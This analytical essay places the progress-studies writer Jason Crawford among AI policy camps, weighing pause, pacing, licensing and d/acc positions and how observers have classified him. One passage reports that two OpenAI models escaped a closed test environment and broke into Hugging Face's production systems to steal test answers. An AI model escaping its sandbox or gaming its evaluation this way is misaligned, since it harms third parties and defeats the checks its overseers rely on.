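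Her counterexample was aviation, where she thinks competent regulators have been good for the industry. This is a strong reply, because aviation has grown enormously under the arrangement Crawford rejects for AI, in which regulators approve designs before airlines may fly them. But the regulators learned what to check from decades of crashes, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Approval also doesn't guarantee safety. Elmore and De Simone's *Pausing AI is Progress* opens with the door that came off a Boeing 737 MAX, an approved aircraft, in midair.

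Elmore takes a different lesson from nuclear history. Her model for a pause is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and can still benefit from civilian nuclear technology. She argues that governments could monitor AI chips because, like nuclear material, they are scarce and come through what is basically one supply chain. She admits that enforcement would be harder than for nuclear weapons, and that better algorithms might eventually make it necessary to monitor software too. Her account therefore supports Crawford's worry that a strict pause could lead to surveillance.

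Events in 2026 complicated his other worry. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Crawford had argued against an approval agency as if companies would otherwise decide for themselves, but that summer officials were deciding case by case. Someone who dislikes arbitrary government might prefer an agency with published standards.

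### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Crawford told Collier that people in the progress community tend to refuse to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. He appealed to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds, as opposed to what the economist Frank Knight called risk, in which the odds are known. On this view, there are too many unknown unknowns for a number to mean anything.

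Collier also objects to p(doom), because it lumps human extinction together with a future in which machines keep people on Earth as if in a nature reserve, and because it can give a false sense of rigour. But she doesn't think the question is unknowable. The arguments she finds serious are about how existing technologies might perform over the next few years or decades. She said that calling this unknowable means claiming that nobody can tell whether AI is heading for a radical transformation or for centuries of business as usual. She found it more plausible to say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but then people would have to argue about the evidence.

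Collier has the stronger argument about the direction of AI. By the summer of 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" thought companies could be close to automating AI research. But Crawford's suspicion of numerical estimates of the risk has also held up. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist quoted by thezvi, said that experts' estimates of the chance of AI destroying civilisation ranged from 2–20 per cent to 90 per cent. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 40 per cent, said his figures would change from day to day.

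Even if Crawford is right not to give a number, that doesn't settle what to do. The signatories also say they can't predict how much automation will speed up AI, and they treat this as a reason to prepare a way to slow it down. Crawford's proposal to harden society follows the same logic, because those defences are worth having whatever the odds. He would need a further reason to say that uncertainty justifies hardening society but not preparing to slow AI down.

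### If progress stops, will it start again?

Crawford may also oppose a pause because he thinks progress is fragile. He told Collier that effective altruists tend to see technology as almost unstoppable, so that opposing it as hard as they can might delay it by a decade or two. The progress community thinks technology depends on people driving it forward. Most inventive periods in history were short and died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept accelerating. If progress is that fragile, a pause could be much harder to end than to begin.

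Elmore unintentionally supports him here. A common objection to a pause is that chips, data and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime, creating an "overhang" that would make AI advance suddenly when work resumed. She answers that manufacturers wouldn't keep making chips that nobody was buying, engineers would take other jobs and might not return, and AI companies might lose their funding. She adds that researchers at AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any. This answers the overhang objection well, but it also describes the kind of collapse in the AI industry that Crawford fears.

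She doesn't regard this as a serious drawback, because one use of a pause would be to find out whether it should ever end. She says campaigners don't owe companies a list of conditions for restarting. Elmore and De Simone's essay does suggest some that might have to come first: trustworthy national and global safeguards, plans for mass unemployment, broad consent (perhaps through a worldwide referendum) and a cultural shift towards caring about future generations. It is hard to imagine the world meeting all of these, so Crawford could reasonably treat such a pause as permanent.

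Crawford's argument that progress is fragile is much weaker against pacing AI development than against pausing it. According to thezvi, Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Crawford was generalising from centuries of economic history and from what he considers fifty years of stagnation, but frontier AI in 2026 shows little sign of dying out for lack of effort.

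Delay does harm even if progress restarts. One reader of *Pausing AI is Progress* objected that he wants an aeroplane to get him somewhere quickly more than he wants it to be safe, and that he wouldn't accept flights that took twice as long in return for 20 per cent more safety. Testing the Covid vaccine for another ten years would also have been harmful. If AI could cure ageing and end poverty, delaying it would prolong disasters that are already happening. Elmore has heard a very personal version of this argument from people who support AI safety work but don't support a pause, because they fear dying before AI can cure death. She thinks rushing would add more danger than it removed, even for someone worried about pandemics or climate change.

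### Who has to prove what?

Pause advocates agree with Crawford on much about progress. Elmore and De Simone write that technology has done incalculable good and that progress includes safety, and Crawford says the same in almost the same words. They accuse accelerationists of putting AI in the same category as the steam engine and the smartphone, and of assuming that the next technology will turn out well because earlier ones did. This criticism applies only partly to Crawford, because one of his four lenses treats AI as quite different from those earlier technologies.

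They also want people to remain in charge. They describe a future in which AI is aligned with human interests and people defer to it on one decision after another until they become "a domesticated species". Crawford expects people to rise into management and then governance. He and Elmore want roughly the same outcome, but she doubts it will come about without a long period of deliberate choice.

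Crawford and Elmore disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Elmore thinks developers owe everyone else a reasonable guarantee of safety and should stop until they can give one. Crawford objects to any agency that sees its job as making sure systems are "proven safe". He wants tests, but they would delay a system only if someone found a problem.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo Research declined to assess it formally. Under Elmore's rule, which requires developers to wait when a test is inconclusive, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back. Crawford took his heading about boiling water from a passage in which Chris Painter asked whether society should wait to act until someone can show that a danger is "clearly realizable". Crawford reprinted the question in full but did not answer it.

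The underlying disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Crawford wants safety work to start early, but he still expects people to find and fix many problems as they go. Elmore compares this to clearing a minefield by walking across it, since surviving one step doesn't show that the next is safe. She thinks people first need time to learn how to control the technology. She acknowledges that Anthropic probably expects dangers to appear gradually and to be easier to catch. An op-ed carried by ArcaMax around the time of GPT-5 observed that no pause had followed the 2023 letter and "nothing fundamentally broke". This is fair criticism of anyone who expected disaster soon after GPT-4, but it doesn't rebut the minefield analogy, because a person can take many safe steps before hitting a mine.

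The best test so far of learning by trial came in July 2026, and both sides can cite it. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their test. The failure was recoverable, and people learned from it. OpenAI restricted the more capable model, and more people took the idea of pacing seriously. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Learning by trial worked because Hugging Face was competent and the models were only trying to get test answers. It won't work for a model that can do irreversible damage before anyone notices.

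Elmore's alternative also has a gap, because many safety researchers say they need the most capable models to test whether their methods work. She suspects that this belief is convenient for companies that earn billions from building the models, and she points to approaches that might make AI safe by design, though she admits she doesn't fully understand them. Her suspicion may be justified, but the researchers could still be right. A commentator quoted by thezvi wrote that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have achieved nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that six extra months could be decisive. If he is right, extra time is worth much more late in development than early, which favours holding a pause in reserve over halting immediately.

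### Amodei's plan against Crawford's list

Searches found no public response from Crawford to the 2026 proposals. Crawford (2026) published *What is happening in the world*, a talk to his institute's staff on technology and politics, in May, two months before the employees' letter. His view of Amodei's proposals therefore has to be inferred from a list he made in 2024, when models were much weaker. James Pethokoukis, another pro-growth writer, did respond to the 2040 plan. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) found its economics unconvincing even for a reader who accepts its account of the technology.

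Crawford would probably like the risk assessments and outside tests, since he asked for thorough testing, but he didn't say whether the law should require it. Placing evaluators inside the laboratories is close to the monitoring he supports, though he might object if they worked for a new agency.

Government power to block a training run is the most likely point of conflict, because Crawford opposes licensing training runs. A licensing rule would make a company wait for approval, whereas a veto would let it proceed unless the government intervened, which leaves the burden of proof roughly where Crawford wants it. In practice, this difference could quickly disappear if companies had to submit a risk assessment before each large run and officials were slow to read it.

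Amodei used to favour transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this dangerously naive, given that he expected powerful AI within a year or two. California had needed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a light transparency law, SB 53. The same objection applies to Crawford's list, which leaves prevention largely to the companies.

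Crawford's list doesn't include the wait of 60 to 90 days on either side. He praised the moratorium before Asilomar, so he doesn't seem to object to a short halt for a definite purpose, at least when researchers choose it. A fixed wait should also be easier for him to accept because it would end on schedule whether or not anyone had proved the model safe. Elmore would probably think it far too little for the same reason.

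## Where have other people placed Crawford among these camps?

On 5 November 2025, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a discussion of AI with Crawford and two other speakers. The center's announcement, *AI Triad*, divided the debate over AI into three schools. Accelerationists see AI as a force for human progress that will bring new innovation and growth. "Safetyists" warn of existential risks that may outpace anyone's ability to control the technology. Skeptics distrust stories of both salvation and doom, and worry that AI will worsen existing inequalities.

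Judging by the line-up, Crawford was probably there as the accelerationist, though the center did not assign anyone to a camp in writing. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was clearly there for the safetyists. Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute and had advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, was there for the skeptics. With those two camps represented, it is hard to see what other role Crawford could have had.

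*AI Triad*, on the student-run academic events site almamater.at, describes the session. The moderator, Jonathan Zittrain, said that he met people in Berkeley who feared a catastrophe and people in San Francisco who were trying to speed AI up. He asked the audience to hum for the view closest to their own, and the response was mixed, with some overlap and some uncertainty. He also invited everyone to improve on the three names, and Kak wanted more optimistic ones. The write-up includes no comment from Crawford on his label.

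Crawford's opening remarks sounded like an accelerationist's. He said AI might be the next stage after the agricultural and industrial ages, with machines taking over mental labour as engines had taken over physical labour. Economic growth had sped up at each earlier stage, and he speculated that an "intelligence age" could sustain growth of 20 per cent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years. He added that this could be good if people managed it well.

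McGrail agreed with much of it. He expected AI to automate mental work within five to ten years, and worried that the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution might be squeezed into a much shorter time. He thought even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe called for precautions, since nobody would board a plane with those odds. Kak objected to the premise. She said the word "transformational" carried unexamined assumptions, and that AI was on its current path because a few giant companies had spent a decade consolidating power. So Crawford, the supposed accelerationist, and McGrail, the safetyist, agreed on the size of the change, though McGrail sided with Kak on the concentration of power.

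### Readers on the forums

Apart from the Harvard event, the public record contains little beyond an interview and some internet forum comments, mostly by people who had chosen to read Crawford. No prominent pause advocate or e/acc supporter seems to have classified him by name. No well-known critic seems to have argued that progress studies is a more polite form of accelerationism either, though that would be an easy charge to make.

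Crawford posted a draft of *Four lenses on AI risks* for comment on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, before he published it on The Roots of Progress in March 2023. It drew a few warm responses. One reader, who had seen many ill-informed takes as the subject went mainstream, congratulated Crawford on immersing himself in the arguments and planned to send the essay to relatives who asked. Another looked forward to seeing where he would "end up falling on this issue". These readers took him for a serious newcomer who had not yet picked a side, which was fair because the essay made four comparisons without reaching a verdict.

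Readers also raised small objections. One wanted a fifth lens, AI as a tool that a selfish user can turn against other people. Another asked why laws and reputations for humans should imply that AI deserves no more freedom than a human.

Another LessWrong reader placed Crawford at the humanist end of techno-optimism. The reader was replying to a post that proposed replacing techno-optimism with "techno-humanism", and thought this unnecessary because techno-optimists were already humanists. The reader's main example was Crawford's blog, which had featured a start-up that makes beautiful sculpture cheaper and a venture that hopes to eliminate tooth decay with bacteria. The reader found accelerationism unattractive by comparison, because it seemed to have no grounded interest in people.

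None of those examples has anything to do with AI. They are good evidence that Crawford cares about human well-being, but that is compatible with almost any view about how fast to build a superintelligence. The word "techno-humanism" doesn't show his view on this either. The post under discussion used it for a view that would accept slower AI progress, which it compared to braking before a sharp bend. Crawford uses the word for his own philosophy, which includes no such provision for slowing down. He knew that others had used the term, and in *On “techno-humanism”* (2024) he offered his paying subscribers some notes on who they were.

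Crawford's essay against e/acc drew more argument when he posted it on the Progress Forum, his movement's discussion site. Several readers defended effective altruism. One complained that the essay had no specific criticism of EA beyond "I don't like the vibes", which is close to what Crawford was saying about e/acc. The same reader thought closing a company could be right if its products were dangerous enough, such as nuclear plants that were certain to melt down.

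Another reader warned Crawford against publishing such an essay at that time. The reader wrote that people were "either for or against" and that anyone who tried to add nuance would probably be sidelined. The prediction was about half right. Two years later Harvard invited Crawford to a discussion, but the only role left for him was that of the accelerationist.

A reader named Robert asked which philosophers progress studies drew on, as effective altruism draws on John Stuart Mill, and suggested the Stoics and Ayn Rand. Crawford replied that his movement needed a better-defined system of values, and that he had so far only referred loosely to humanism. He agreed that Rand mattered, especially for her view of productive work as noble and of scientists, inventors and business leaders as heroes. He shares this admiration for builders with the accelerationists, which probably explains some of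 the confusion between his views and theirs.

### Crawford and d/acc

A reader commenting on the e/acc essay from The Roots of Progress called Crawford's views "suspiciously similar" to those in Buterin's *My techno-optimism* and asked whether he had any thoughts about it. Crawford replied, "I liked Vitalik's post and generally agree".

Crawford's one-line reply in a comment thread is the clearest sign of where he stands among the movements, though he didn't say which parts he agreed with. The reply covers only the first version of d/acc. Buterin didn't propose his emergency cut in the world's computing power until January 2025, so the reply isn't evidence that Crawford supports that proposal.

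By March 2025 people around d/acc evidently thought Crawford's ideas were relevant to them. In *Links and short notes, 2025-03-18* he reported that he had spoken at "d/acc Day", on a programme that also included Buterin and the technologists Juan Benet and Mary Lou Jepsen. His heading for the item was "The 150-year history of d/acc". The name d/acc was less than two years old, so the heading suggests that he regards it as a new word for an old practice. That would fit his histories of insurers and engineers who made dangerous products safer. Speaking at the event doesn't make him a member of the d/acc camp, though, and he still calls his own view solutionism.

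### A movement of its own

In early 2025, Samuel Arbesman interviewed Crawford for the podcast of Lux Capital, a venture capital firm (*Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*), and asked him where the progress movement ends. Arbesman thought the boundary was unclear. Some well-known writers, such as Steven Pinker and Charles Mann, seemed sympathetic to the movement without being members, and effective altruism and e/acc seemed sometimes connected with it and sometimes separate. Crawford's answer is his fullest attempt to draw the boundary himself.

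He thought most of the movement shared a few ideas. Its members believe that progress is real and that something went very right in the last couple of centuries. They judge progress by human well-being, and they believe in agency, meaning that the future depends partly on what people choose to do. He said they disagree about a lot else, especially politics.

Crawford considered EA close to the progress movement. He knew people who belonged to both, and he called the quarrel between them the "narcissism of small differences" when compared with mainstream culture. He thought EA was somewhat more rationalistic and the progress movement more empirical, but he attributed much of the difference to temperament, which argument rarely changes. Collier began her 2024 dialogue with him from a similar view, that both movements see technology as the fundamental influence on human life and want to steer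 it. EA's funders have acted as if they agree. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier supported Crawford's work, created a $120 million fund for "abundance and growth", which he reported in the same newsletter as d/acc Day.

Crawford put e/acc outside the boundary. Arbesman suggested that it was closer to a meme than a movement, but Crawford had read the manifestos and thought that anyone who took them seriously as philosophy was "reifying progress into almost an independent force in the universe" and treating that force as an end in itself. He recalled reading in some of them that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well join it. He found this contrary to both humanism and agency. This objection is much better than his complaint about "memes and vibes" in his 2023 essay.

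It is also Crawford's own account of his movement, and he has an interest in making it look distinct. His boundary excludes e/acc, but it wouldn't exclude Holly Elmore, who shares all three beliefs and still wants an indefinite halt. Crawford's tests all concern what progress is and whom it is for, so a person could pass them all and still favour almost any AI policy.

### Why the answers differ

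Observers have placed Crawford differently largely because they used different criteria. Under the Berkman Klein definitions, an accelerationist mainly stresses the promise of AI, while a safetyist mainly stresses its dangers. Crawford stresses the promise, so he counts as an accelerationist, as does nearly everyone in the progress movement. The definition doesn't require an accelerationist to oppose safety work.

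Other people use the same word more narrowly. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, published less than three weeks before the event, credits Zittrain with the triad but describes the camps largely by the policies they want. Her accelerationists follow Andreessen and favour minimal oversight and voluntary industry standards. Her safetyists want licences for the most capable models, compulsory audits before release and an international regime. Crawford opposes licences and relies heavily on companies' voluntary promises, so he would be closer to the accelerationists here too, though for a different reason. The fit is loose because he also wants thorough testing and insists that people have a choice about AI, which Tran's accelerationists consider inevitable.

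McGrail doesn't fit Tran's description very well either. At Harvard he asked for transparency from developers, outside audits and tests before release, but not for heavy-handed regulation yet. Much of this resembles what Crawford told Collier he would accept. They would probably disagree about how much to make compulsory. McGrail also suggested that government should moderate the pace of the race between laboratories.

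Crawford is harder to place when the camps are sorted by their views on risk. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) chose three groups by how each assesses the risks of AI, which they considered the most direct way to tell them apart. They used one text to represent each group: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute for critics of present harms. They describe those who fear extinction as pushing for centralised control and the accelerationists as rejecting regulation. Crawford takes the possibility of a misaligned AI seriously and rejects centralised control, so he doesn't fit comfortably in either group. Using Andreessen to represent accelerationism makes the category narrower than the one Harvard needed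 to include Crawford, though Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is a snapshot and doesn't cover every position.

One reader on the Progress Forum suggested placing people by how they weigh risk instead of by camp. If AI might cure diseases but might also cause extinction, the right speed depends on how likely extinction is and whether you count future generations or only people now alive. Someone who counts everyone and thinks the danger is great might accept a thousand-year delay for a little more safety. Someone who thinks the danger is small and cares mostly about people alive today will be closer to e/acc. The method is sensible, but it can't place Crawford, because he has defended his movement's refusal to put a probability on catastrophe. The LessWrong reader who was waiting in 2023 to see where he would end up still has no probability from him to go on.

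Some writers have tried to replace the camps altogether. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen proposed "coceleration", in which people develop AI's abilities and its safety together and keep safety well supplied. He doesn't classify Crawford and names him only in the acknowledgements, along with more than a hundred others, including both Andreessen and Elmore. Nielsen is more doubtful of AI companies than Crawford is. He thinks markets undersupply some kinds of safety, and he advised people not to work for organisations building human-level AI unless those organisations were making major sacrifices for safety.

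Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers to judge a policy by whether it leaves room for experiment and competition or tries to keep everything under control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) calls these approaches "dynamism" and "stasis", terms she takes from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. She counts licences for training AI models as stasis, and thinks outside audits and defensive technology suit a dynamic world. She also insists that a busy economy run by machines, with humans dead or powerless, would not count as dynamism. Toner does not mention Crawford, but he shares her dislike of licensing and her concern for human agency, so her test would probably put them on the same side. However, he had singled her out for criticism over the fight at OpenAI in his earlier essay on e/acc.
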